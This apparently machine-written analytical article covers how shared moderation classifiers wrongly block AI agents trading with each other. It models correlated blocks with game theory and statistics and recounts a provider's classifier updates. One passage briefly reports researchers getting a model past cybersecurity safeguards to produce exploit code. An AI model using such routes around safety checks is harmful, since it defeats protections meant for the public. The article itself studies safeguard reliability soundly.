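# Correlated blocking when many AI agents share one moderation classifier

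## What does it mean for many AI agents to share one moderation classifier?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf by, for example, sending messages, placing orders or running code. Many agents use a language model hosted by a provider such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. The provider often also runs a moderation classifier, a second and usually smaller model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Because one provider's classifier screens traffic for many customers, agents that belong to different firms and do business with each other can share the same classifier. Its mistakes can then become a common-mode error, which is an engineering term for a single fault that makes several components fail together.

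Few studies directly address how those mistakes affect dealings between the agents, or whether it matters that the mistakes can happen at the same time. The evidence comes from providers' documentation, records of real failures and established game theory, and small calculations have to fill some of the gaps.

### A swap of solvents

Suppose a paint maker has too much acetone and a cleaning-products firm has too much isopropyl alcohol. Their purchasing agents, which run on the same provider, agree to a harmless swap: by five o'clock, each will order its own warehouse to release the drums. Because the orders name industrial chemicals and quantities, the provider's classifier may block one or both. If it blocks both, no drums move and the agents can try again the next day. If it blocks only one, one firm ships its drums and the other doesn't.

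The solvent order is invented, but it is very close to a case described by dw-eastwind (2026) in *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's question forum. A user of a quotation system for industrial safety equipment asked for a gas detection tube, a standard workplace instrument. The provider's filter rejected the query because it rated one category of harm at medium severity. The post is one developer's account, and the developer could only guess that a chemical term in the product name had set off the filter.

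### From choice to execution

The classifier screens the paint maker's agent at two stages before an order goes to the warehouse. It first screens what the agent's model reads, including its instructions, the stock list and the other agent's last message. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. For an agent in a negotiation, that presumably includes its counterpart's messages. If the input passes, the model writes the release order and the classifier screens that as well, often while the model is still writing. The agent's own software sends the order to the warehouse only after it passes this second check.

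*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier scores how likely the complete output is to be harmful, and the output stops once the score passes a fixed threshold. Ordering acetone is far removed from making a weapon, but the order's wording resembles that of a request for something worse, and the classifier's only input is the text.

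In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output checks of that early 2025 design with a classifier that reads the output together with the input. They also added a first stage that uses little compute, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the second stage, which uses more. To set the threshold in their tests, they chose a target refusal rate and tuned a classifier until it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. In a trial on real traffic, their final system flagged 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported.

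Those numbers are small, but they are averages over everyone, and most people don't order solvents. Two firms that trade chemicals all day should expect a higher rate, though the averages don't show how much higher.

Other providers use grades instead of a single score. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that sorts both prompts and completions into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. The default setting filters at medium, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. If dw-eastwind kept that default, the gas tube was exactly at the filtering threshold.

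### Why providers block harmless messages on purpose

A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless action and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite. As long as some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

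Providers set their classifiers to err toward blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign". Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and it means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For its model Claude Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost every biology query because a missed request could help someone build a biological weapon, while a wrongful block frustrates a legitimate user.

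That reasoning is hard to fault from the provider's perspective, but it considers only the frustration of the user whose request the classifier blocked. It leaves out the effect on the firm on the other side of the deal, which has already sent its truck.

The margin also means that a wrongful block often results from policy, not a temporary glitch. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the safeguards as tuned first for robustness, so benign technical work sometimes triggers them. It also warns developers that resending the same request produces the same refusal, so retrying won't help the paint maker's agent.

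### What takes the place of the blocked action

After a block, a default replaces the agent's intended action. The default depends on the provider and on how carefully the agent's builder prepared for blocks.

- A refusal. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company shows what a developer's software receives: a normal, successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, often with no content at all. Monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. Microsoft's service returns an error for a blocked prompt, and missing or cut-off text for a blocked output.
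- Silence. If the builder wrote no code for an empty response, the agent may simply send nothing. The other agent then waits.
- A delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated check that can hold up a response, after which the response continues or never appears. If the warehouse closes at five, a check that ends at ten past five is a block.
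- A fallback, meaning that another, usually less capable, model handles the request. On Anthropic's developer interface this happens only if the developer has configured it, and if the second model is overloaded the refusal stands. (An overload is most likely when many agents fall back at once.) Only the agent that received the refusal moves to the weaker model, as Bricken and colleagues note, so two agents can go on negotiating with unequal models.
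- A halted session. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refused turn in the company's hosted agent service ends and the session goes idle. On the ordinary interface, refusals continue until the developer removes or rewrites the offending turn, or clears the conversation. OpenAI can go further after repeated high-risk requests and cut off a whole organisation's access to a model, which would stop every agent that organisation runs on it.

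Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that Anthropic once planned another default, in which it would degrade responses to certain requests about building frontier language models without telling the user. The company dropped the plan after an outcry and switched to a visible fallback. An invisible default would be the worst default for two agents trying to work out why a deal went wrong, since even the blocked agent would not know it had been blocked.

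All of this assumes that the classifier is running. When it is down or unreachable, a system can fail open or fail closed. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* defines failing open as letting the request proceed without changes and failing closed as rejecting it. In that product, Google's screening service, Model Armor, fails closed by default. In Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the same service fails open, so the platform skips the screening and continues. Microsoft also lets requests through unfiltered. By contrast, OpenAI advises developers who add their own review of an agent's actions to fail closed when that review is unavailable.

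When many agents share one moderation classifier, an outage affects all of them at once. If the system is set to fail closed, all the agents are blocked, whatever they were doing. If it is set to fail open, they all continue without screening.

### The intended action and the executed one

The paint maker's agent intended to deliver. What it actually did was not deliver. The intended action is the one the agent would have carried out if the screening had let everything through, and the executed action is what happened. (Put this way, the definition also covers a block on the input, where the model never got as far as writing the order.)

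Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, calls this gap execution noise. The usual example is a trembling hand that presses the wrong button. A block counts as execution noise because the other agent cannot see intentions, only that no drums came. It cannot tell a classifier's refusal from a broken printer or a change of mind, so it has to allow for the chance of any of them when deciding whether to send its own drums.

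Blocks are an unusual kind of noise, though. A block can turn "deliver" into "do not deliver", but never the reverse. The blocked agent often knows what happened when its counterpart does not. The standard trembling-hand models also usually assume that each agent's errors are independent, and a shared classifier puts that assumption in doubt.

The main concern here is wrongful blocks, but a correct block can also disrupt the other party. Suppose someone at the cleaning-products firm had slipped a restricted substance into the order. The block would be correct, but the paint maker's drums would still be on the road with nothing coming back. Only a correct block, though, prevents some harm that can be weighed against the disruption.

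### The exchange game

The swap reduces to a small game in which each agent chooses whether to deliver, without knowing what the other has done. The payoffs below are illustrative. The first number in each cell is the paint maker's payoff, and the second is the cleaning-products firm's.

| | Cleaning firm delivers | Cleaning firm does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Paint maker delivers | 4, 4 | −2.5, 1 |
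| Paint maker does not deliver | 1, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

If both deliver, each gets what it needs and clears its surplus. A firm that delivers alone loses its drums and pays for the truck. A firm that receives without sending gains something, but it still has its surplus and now has an angry partner, so it ends up with 1 instead of 4. Because free goods are worth less than an honest swap, neither agent wants to cheat, and each worries only about being the one that delivers alone. If free goods were worth more, each agent would be tempted to cheat, and this would be a different problem.

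An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Without blocks, "both deliver" is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to not delivering would drop from 4 to 1. "Neither delivers" is another, since an agent that switched to delivering would drop from 0 to −2.5. A third, in which both agents randomise, matters little in what follows. Everyone is better off when both agents deliver, but if each expects the other not to, neither has a reason to deliver.

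Which of the two should a wary agent lean towards? One standard answer is risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better when the other agent is equally likely to take either. At even odds, delivering earns (4 − 2.5)/2 = 0.75 on average and not delivering earns (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so "both deliver" is risk-dominant. It wins narrowly. If *p* is the chance that the other agent's drums arrive, delivering pays when

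4*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*) > *p*,

which works out to *p* > 5/11, or about 45%. Anything that makes delivering alone more likely eats into that slim lead.

Blocks do that, and how much depends on their correlation as well as their frequency. The block rate, *q*, is the probability that the classifier blocks a given agent's action in a given round. The block correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if the two agents' blocks are independent and 1 if the classifier always blocks them together. More blocking is obviously worse for the swap, so isolating the effect of correlation requires comparing two worlds with the same *q* but different *ρ*.

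Take a block rate of 10%, far above the averages that Cunningham and colleagues measured but easy to calculate with, and let both agents intend to deliver:

| What is executed | Independent blocks (*ρ* = 0) | Blocks always together (*ρ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both deliver | 81% | 90% |
| Only one delivers | 18% | 0% |
| Neither delivers | 1% | 10% |

In both worlds, each agent's own record shows one order in ten failing to go out. In the first world, nearly every block leaves one firm with an empty warehouse and nothing in return. That never happens in the second world, but the whole swap falls through ten times as often.

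## Why do blocks coincide, and how is the correlation measured?

The block correlation *ρ* between agents that share a classifier depends mostly on how similar their texts are, plus a few events that stop agents whatever their texts contain. The classifier evaluates text, so it may stop an order to release acetone and pass an order to release isopropyl alcohol. That difference comes from what the two agents read and wrote. The classifier adds little randomness of its own, since a resent request is usually refused again. Sharing a classifier therefore does not by itself make blocks simultaneous. Real pairs of agents fall somewhere between independent and always blocked together, depending on the cause.

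### What makes blocks coincide

The most direct cause is a text that several agents have all read, such as a safety data sheet or a marketplace's product listing. Because providers screen what the model reads as well as what it writes, one phrase that triggers the classifier can stop every agent that reads it. A single word may be enough. Yoshioka (2025), in a post on Microsoft's question forum, reported that a model refused every prompt consisting of the Japanese word for a bean-filled pancake, but answered when he spelled the word with different characters. He had switched off the content filters, so something else could have caused the refusals, but a classifier with that quirk would stop every agent that read a menu containing the word. This kind of block lasts until someone removes the text or the provider changes the classifier, and it affects only agents that read the text. Agents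 negotiating with each other are especially exposed because they read each other's messages, and so share more text than unrelated agents do.

Agents can also be blocked together because they deal with the same topic in different words. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, where Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs were hard. Solvent orders may similarly be hard for a moderation classifier, since so many of them resemble more harmful requests. Topic blocks affect a whole trade and can last for months, until the provider retrains the classifier or relaxes its policy.

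Agents built on the same language model probably also resemble one another in wording, which should raise *ρ*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents with the same base model, training or prompting can produce correlated outputs and errors, even when their designers expected them to be independent. But the Knight and Leveson result involved separate programs, which suggests that two separately trained classifiers would also make errors on some of the same orders. Part of the topic correlation would therefore remain if the two firms used different providers, so it should not all be attributed to sharing a classifier.

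A third cause is a change to the classifier itself. Suppose the provider lowers the blocking threshold from a score of 0.8 to 0.7. From that moment, the classifier blocks every text that scores between those values, which it previously let through. An agent whose texts all score below 0.7, as a florist's might, is unaffected. Retraining has a similar effect but is harder to predict, because scores can move in both directions. The change lasts until the next version or a rollback, and the number of customers it affects depends on how many use the same settings. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes default safety settings that customers can configure and that apply to all the models in its Azure OpenAI service except Whisper, a speech model. A change to those defaults would affect the customers who had kept them, which is probably most of them.

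A classifier outage can block many agents at once even when their texts are not similar. If the system fails closed, meaning it blocks everything while the classifier is down, even the florist's agent is blocked until the outage ends.

The last cause is account-level enforcement, such as OpenAI's practice of cutting off an organisation after repeated high-risk requests. According to its page about GPT-5, OpenAI first returns an error and sends a warning email, then ends access only if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. *Cybersecurity checks* also describes a seven-day period, after which access normally returns, and notes that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security work. The correlation depends on an optional field called a safety identifier, a code for the end user behind each request. When this field is provided, OpenAI may suspend only the user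 concerned, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organisation.

Account-level enforcement is almost perfectly correlated within a firm and almost uncorrelated between firms. If OpenAI suspends the paint maker, all the paint maker's agents stop for days while the cleaning firm's agents keep shipping, which is bad for the swap. The exception is a purchasing platform that runs agents for both firms under one account, where a suspension without customer identifiers stops both sides. Identifiers would spare the platform's other customers, but they could also mean that only one side of the swap stops.

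### Individual, local and global noise

Multi-agent learning theory, which studies how several programs learn to act in a shared environment, has names for these patterns. Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model a fleet of agents, such as delivery vehicles, whose moves do not always come out as planned. Each agent has a state (where it is) and an action (what it tries to do), and chance then disturbs the result in one of three ways:

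- Under individual noise, each agent gets its own independent disturbance. One van hits a red light and another doesn't.
- Under local noise, all agents with the same state and the same action get the same disturbance, while agents in other situations get separate ones. A closed bridge delays every van that tries to cross it.
- Under global noise, one disturbance applies to everybody, like a snowstorm over the whole city.

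For an agent behind a classifier, the state is roughly what it has read, and the action is the message or order it is about to send. A fail-closed outage is global noise. Individual noise arises because the language model phrases the same order slightly differently each time, and one version may score just over the threshold. The other causes are local noise. Shared text is the clearest case, and a shared topic also fits if "same situation" can mean "similar situation". A moved threshold affects the agents whose texts score between the old and new thresholds. Account-level enforcement fits if the agent's state includes whose account it uses.

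Local noise is therefore the closest fit overall, though a loose one. Pezzetti and colleagues require the state and action to match exactly, and they assume disturbances are independent from one situation to the next. Topics overlap, however, so a classifier that is oversensitive to mentions of acetone is probably oversensitive to mentions of isopropyl alcohol too. Their agents also work as a team, unlike the two firms, but the definitions don't depend on that.

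One of their results applies directly here. In all three models, the noise that any single agent faces has the same distribution once it is averaged over all possible disturbances. If a purchasing agent loses one order in a hundred, its own record can't show whether it lost that order alone or along with the whole industry. Finding out requires comparing the records of several agents.

### One draw for everybody, or one each

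The usual assumption of independence looks weak for blocks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) starts its reliability calculations from this assumption, so if each model call goes wrong with probability *p*, two calls both go wrong with probability *p*². The paper justifies this by giving each call a different random seed. But changing the seed only varies the wording of a solvent order, and every version is still a solvent order.

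A small change to the model allows for correlation. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, study groups of agents that vote, and they assume that with probability *ρ* all the agents in a group share one outcome, while otherwise each gets its own. Applied to blocks, the model works in two steps:

1. With probability *ρ*, a single draw decides for everyone. It blocks all the agents with probability *q* and none of them otherwise.
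2. With probability 1 − *ρ*, each agent gets a separate draw and is blocked with probability *q*.

Each agent's block rate is *q* in either case, so changing *ρ* changes only how often agents are blocked together. In the fleet model's terms, this mixes global and individual noise. To represent local noise, the group should contain only agents in the same situation, such as the solvent traders, rather than all of the provider's customers.

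The chance that the classifier blocks both of two agents follows by adding the two steps:

P(both blocked) = *ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)*q*² = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

The first term, *q*², is the probability that both agents are blocked if their blocks are independent, and the second is the increase due to the shared draw. Dividing that increase by *q*(1 − *q*), the variance of one agent's yes-or-no block, gives *ρ*. This ratio is the ordinary definition of a correlation, so *ρ* is both the probability of a shared draw and the correlation between the two agents' blocks.

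For the swap, the more important quantity is the risk of delivering alone. The chance that the other agent is blocked and mine is not equals *q* minus the chance that both are:

*q* − *q*² − *ρq*(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*).

My order goes out with probability 1 − *q*, and dividing by that gives the one-sided block risk:

*e* = *q*(1 − *ρ*).

This is the probability that the other side's drums don't come, given that mine have left. At *q* = 10% it is 10% with independent blocks, 5% at *ρ* = 0.5, and zero when the classifier always blocks both agents together. Correlation reduces a firm's risk of delivering alone in proportion to *ρ*. But if a firm has just been blocked, the chance that its partner is blocked too is *q* + *ρ*(1 − *q*), which grows with *ρ*.

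### A hundred agents at once

With more than two agents, the number blocked in a round matters as well. Call it *S*. Its average is *Nq* for *N* agents, whatever the correlation. To find the variance, add up *N* individual variances of *q*(1 − *q*) and then a covariance of *ρq*(1 − *q*) for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(*S*) = *Nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, even a small *ρ* matters in a large group.

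No measurement of *ρ* for a shared moderation classifier seems to be public. The nearest figures are for agents' own mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if errors were independent, with a correlation of 0.612. The 3.53 multiple should not be applied to blocks, because it depends heavily on the error rate. By the formula for two agents, a correlation of 0.612 at a block rate of 1% would make joint blocks about 62 times as common as under independence.

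With a smaller *ρ* of 0.3, 100 agents and *q* = 1%, the classifier blocks one agent per round on average, the same as without correlation. With independent blocks, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.99, or about 1. With *ρ* = 0.3, the variance is 0.99 × 30.7 = 30.4 and the standard deviation is about 5.5.

Correlation lowers the chance that at least one agent is blocked. With independent blocks, all 100 agents go unblocked with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one is blocked in 63% of rounds. In the mixture model, separate draws happen in only 70% of rounds, and the shared draw adds a block in 0.3% of all rounds, so at least one agent is blocked in about 45% of rounds. The average remains one blocked agent per round because small incidents are less frequent but about one round in 330 stops all 100 agents.

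An operator who counts incidents would conclude that the correlated system is more reliable, until a round in which all the agents are blocked at once.

### Why a single correlation can mislead

The mixture model conveniently treats a shared shock as all or nothing, but a shock can also be partial. In another standard model, the beta-binomial, all agents share a block rate that varies from round to round. The rate follows a beta distribution, a bell-shaped or lopsided curve with shape parameters *α* and *β*. Given the rate, each agent is blocked independently. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori show in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* that the correlation is then 1/(*α* + *β* + 1). Choosing *α* ≈ 0.023 and *β* = 2.31 gives the same *q* = 1% and *ρ* = 0.3 as before. The table compares the results, which are all calculated, not measured.

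| 100 agents, *q* = 1% | Independent | Mixture, *ρ* = 0.3 | Beta-binomial, *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number blocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| At least one blocked | 63% | 45% | 9% |
| At least ten blocked | under 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| All 100 blocked | practically never | 0.3% | under 1 in a million |

The last two columns have the same *q* and *ρ* but little else in common. A firm that can cope with ten blocked agents but not eleven should greatly prefer the mixture, while a firm that needs only one of the hundred agents to get through should prefer the beta-binomial. Pairwise correlation describes only two agents at a time, so it cannot determine how often fifty or a hundred stop together.

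Banks have long faced this problem with loans, which also tend to default together. In *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, Babbs and Johnson (1999) considered 1,000 loans with a 5% chance of default each and a pairwise correlation of 7.66%. They found that these two numbers allow the chance of 200 or more defaults to be anything from zero to 14.1%. Three models then in use all gave 3.3% or 3.4%. Babbs and Johnson concluded that such estimates depend much more on the assumed shape of the distribution than on the measured default rate and correlation.

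The causes of blocks give some guidance about the shape of the distribution. A fail-closed outage is all or nothing, as in the mixture. Retraining or a burst of traffic on a touchy topic raises the block rate for many agents by varying amounts, which is closer to the beta-binomial. A provider that has both problems would need a model with both parts, and a single *ρ* would not be enough to describe it.

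### Estimating the correlation from logs

An operator can estimate *ρ* from a log that records, for every round, which agents tried to act and which of them the classifier blocked. Each round should exclude agents that had nothing to send, since the classifier had no chance to block them. To measure false positives, someone also has to check at least a sample of the blocks to see which were wrongful.

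We can estimate *ρ* using only the number of agents blocked in each round. If *S* agents out of *N* are blocked, then *S*(*S* − 1) of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs are blocked together. The average of that fraction over all rounds estimates P(both blocked), a shortcut that Hisakado and colleagues also use. Subtracting *q*² and dividing by *q*(1 − *q*) gives *ρ*.

Suppose a log covers 100 agents over 1,000 rounds. In 600 rounds the classifier blocked exactly one agent, in 10 rounds it blocked 40, and in the rest it blocked none. That makes 1,000 blocks in 100,000 attempts, so *q* = 1%. Only the ten bad rounds contain any joint blocks, and each has 40 × 39 = 1,560 blocked pairs out of 9,900. Averaged over all 1,000 rounds, P(both blocked) is 0.00158, and the estimate is

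*ρ* = (0.00158 − 0.0001)/0.0099 ≈ 0.15.

The estimate depends entirely on ten rounds. If the operator had looked only at the other 990, it would have come out just below zero. If all ten bad rounds happened during one afternoon's outage, they are really a single event, and the operator can't reliably estimate how often simultaneous blocking happens from one event. For the same reason, a quarter without simultaneous blocking is weak evidence that *ρ* is low.

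The formulas for joint blocks and for *e* hold only for the Pearson coefficient, so it matters which correlation the software reports. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. For yes-or-no errors, they used φ*K* instead of the Pearson coefficient because φ*K* can detect more kinds of dependence. That is a reasonable choice for finding out whether errors are related, but putting a φ*K* value into these formulas gives a wrong answer.

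Pooling different topics is a worse mistake. Suppose one deal in ten in a marketplace involves chemicals. The classifier blocks each side of a chemical deal independently, with probability 10%, and never blocks anything else. Over all deals, *q* is 1%. Both sides are blocked in 0.1% of deals, ten times what independence predicts, so the pooled *ρ* is about 0.09 and the one-sided block risk is about 0.9%. But a chemical trader faces a one-sided risk of 9%, with no protection from correlation, and a stationery trader faces no risk. Traders know what they are selling, so the operator should calculate *q* and *ρ* separately for each topic.

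Changes in the block rate over time have a similar effect. If the classifier blocks 0.1% of orders for nine weeks and, after an update, 9.1% in the tenth, the pooled log again shows *q* = 1%, and *ρ* is about 0.07 even if blocks are independent within every week. The pooled figure is partly right here, because the jump is a shared shock to agents that don't know about the update. But the shock persists, so a block today makes a block tomorrow more likely, and an agent that has noticed the change should use the tenth week's numbers. The operator needs separate estimates for each version of the classifier and should record outages and account suspensions as separate events.

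Splitting the log too finely leaves no variation to correlate, because with a fixed classifier, a group of identical texts would be either always blocked or never blocked. A sensible split uses only what the agents know when they decide, which is usually the topic and perhaps the classifier version, but not whether a particular phrase will trigger the classifier.

An operator has only its own agents' logs. A single week-long suspension could produce a correlation close to 1 among the paint maker's purchasing agents, but the paint maker's logs would not show whether the cleaning firm's agents were working that week. Measuring *ρ* between the two firms requires both sets of logs, which normally only the provider or a marketplace that hosts both firms has.

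## What is known about how real shared classifiers fail?

The fullest public record of a shared classifier's mistakes comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and has adjusted several times since. Most of that record is Anthropic's own announcements, with some outside tests and user complaints. These sources show fairly clearly that wrongful blocks concentrate on certain topics, and that a new version of the classifier can change which requests are wrongly blocked for a whole customer base. They don't show how often the classifier blocked both sides of the same deal.

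### What set off the classifiers at launch

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a request fell into one of these areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the older model, because it preferred to release Fable 5 early with overly broad safeguards rather than later with better ones. The paint maker would have had reason to worry that an order to release twenty drums of acetone would be treated as a chemistry request, even though it is about logistics.

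The company put the overall trigger rate at less than 5% of sessions. That figure should not be used as the block rate *q*. It includes correct triggers, so the false positive rate must be lower, and it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. If every session had 50 requests and each request had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions would include a trigger. This conversion is only rough, because real triggers cluster in sessions about biology or security.

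What happened to a flagged prompt depended on the product. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a survey of outside tests in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. On the API, this fallback was optional.

Correlated blocks protect both sides of the swap only if the same default follows each block. Suppose the paint maker runs its agent in one of Anthropic's apps, while the cleaning-products firm built its own on the API without the fallback. The classifier flags both orders. Opus 4.8 writes the paint maker's order and the drums leave, but the cleaning firm's software receives an empty response and sends nothing, so only the paint maker delivers.

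The harm can also depend on when an agent is stopped. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task. An agent that stops before it has promised anything does little harm to its partner, but if it stops between the promise and the delivery, the partner may already have acted on the promise, for example by sending a truck.

### Where the blocks fell

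Several organisations that test language models tried to measure Fable 5 in June, but its classifiers interfered with the tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their results, which vary greatly with the subject of the test. The first row gives Anthropic's own figure for comparison.

| Source of requests | Unit | Share that triggered a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data on real use | Sessions | Under 5% |
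| Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests run by Artificial Analysis | Tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test | Questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Tasks | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | Questions | Nearly 100% |

Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions. The clearest evidence of clustering comes from Vals AI, which scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the score on the company's overall index, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the classifiers must have blocked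 at least 37.6% of that test.

The 35% figure for Agents' Last Exam is less certain. The testers reported a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% for tasks in which Opus 4.8 took part, and 22.0% for all tasks. If the last number is a weighted average of the other two, Opus 4.8 took part in only about 15% of the tasks. The testers may have counted refusals differently, but the 35% figure should be checked before it is used in a calculation.

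Test questions are also harder and more scientific than ordinary business messages, so none of these rates applies directly to purchasing agents. The difference between subjects is more informative than any single rate, and it is too large to be explained by how the testers counted.

Within a subject, particular words seem to matter. According to *False Positives*, a trade press article, blocks on programming work were common when the files or prompts contained terms such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". In the programming language Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword for code where some automatic checks are relaxed. Two agents that maintain the same Rust program will both read it many times a day. This is a plain example of correlation caused by shared text, although the article relies on reported cases, not a controlled test.

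Users' complaints mostly fit the same pattern. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected screenshots from early July in which the safeguards flagged school-level biology questions, including ones about mitochondria and caterpillars. People post the absurd cases, so the screenshots can't be used to estimate how often such blocks happen, but they do show that several unconnected people hit the same kind of block within a day or two of each other.

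*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the classifier fired on the first turn of nearly every session on his account. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!", with no files loaded and no tools used.

The topic of what he typed can't explain that. If the polite word he used had been the trigger, the tool would have failed for everyone who used it. Since the problem followed his account, something the software attached to his sessions may have set off the classifier, but his report doesn't establish what. This matters to an operator because a block that follows an account affects only one party, as an account suspension does.

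### What happened when the classifier changed

Anthropic first retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within weeks of the launch, after researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often.

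So one report about one technique changed the treatment of ordinary programmers who had nothing to do with it. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson had already warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). An agent's builder therefore can't assume last month's block rate will hold.

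The same episode included a much larger common-mode stoppage that was not a classifier error. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for nearly three weeks, restoring access on 1 July. If a log recorded the failed requests from this period as blocks, the correlation between agents would be close to 1, but it would not be evidence about the classifier.

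In the next large change, Anthropic announced on 7 August that it had rewritten the rules behind the biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it on new examples. In the company's testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products combined, so the drop in any one product may have been larger or smaller. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The announcement included no changes for chemistry, so the solvent traders' situation is roughly unchanged.

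Anthropic later described the same improvement more narrowly. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model in September, reports the 85% drop for fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, rather than for all biology fallbacks. The narrower version is safer to rely on, since the company left the blocks on professional research in place.

The update is good news for biology users, but it has a side effect that the exchange game makes visible. Take two clinics whose agents must each send the other a set of lab results. At launch, the classifier blocked nearly everything of this kind, so neither side sent anything and neither side was left exposed. Suppose the block rate was close to 100% and the update removed 85% of the blocks, leaving *q* at about 15%. The chance that the classifier blocks exactly one of the two agents is

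2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*).

The share of exchanges blocked on only one side is zero at *q* = 100%. At *q* = 15%, it is 25.5% if blocks are independent and still about 13% if *ρ* = 0.5. The share that goes through on both sides rises from zero to between 72% and 79%. The clinics are far better off, but a sizeable minority of exchanges now fail on one side, which hardly ever happened before. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the actual block rate for such messages before or after August. The general point doesn't depend on them, because one-sided blocks are most common at a block rate of 50%, and relaxing a classifier from near-total blocking first moves the rate towards 50%.

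With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also relaxed the cybersecurity classifier and expected about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session on average. Elsewhere in the same announcement, the company described this as 60% fewer false positives. But part of the reduction came from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously blocked on purpose. Allowing that activity reduces the number of blocks without making the classifier more accurate, so the 60% figure overstates the drop in false positives.

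According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the current version, the model's safeguards still send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models. Security and life-science teams can apply for adjusted safeguards. If one firm in a deal gets them and its partner doesn't, the two firms no longer face quite the same classifier.

The evidence that these changes reached everyone at once comes mostly from the company's own statements. There is little reason to doubt them, since a provider that replaces a central classifier replaces it for all the traffic that passes through it. Understanding AI provides a little independent evidence. Its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and got the weaker model, then asked again shortly afterwards and got a normal answer. An update would explain the change, but so would a question that scored right at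 the threshold. A proper test would have run the same few hundred questions before and after each update, and none of the published figures comes from such a test.

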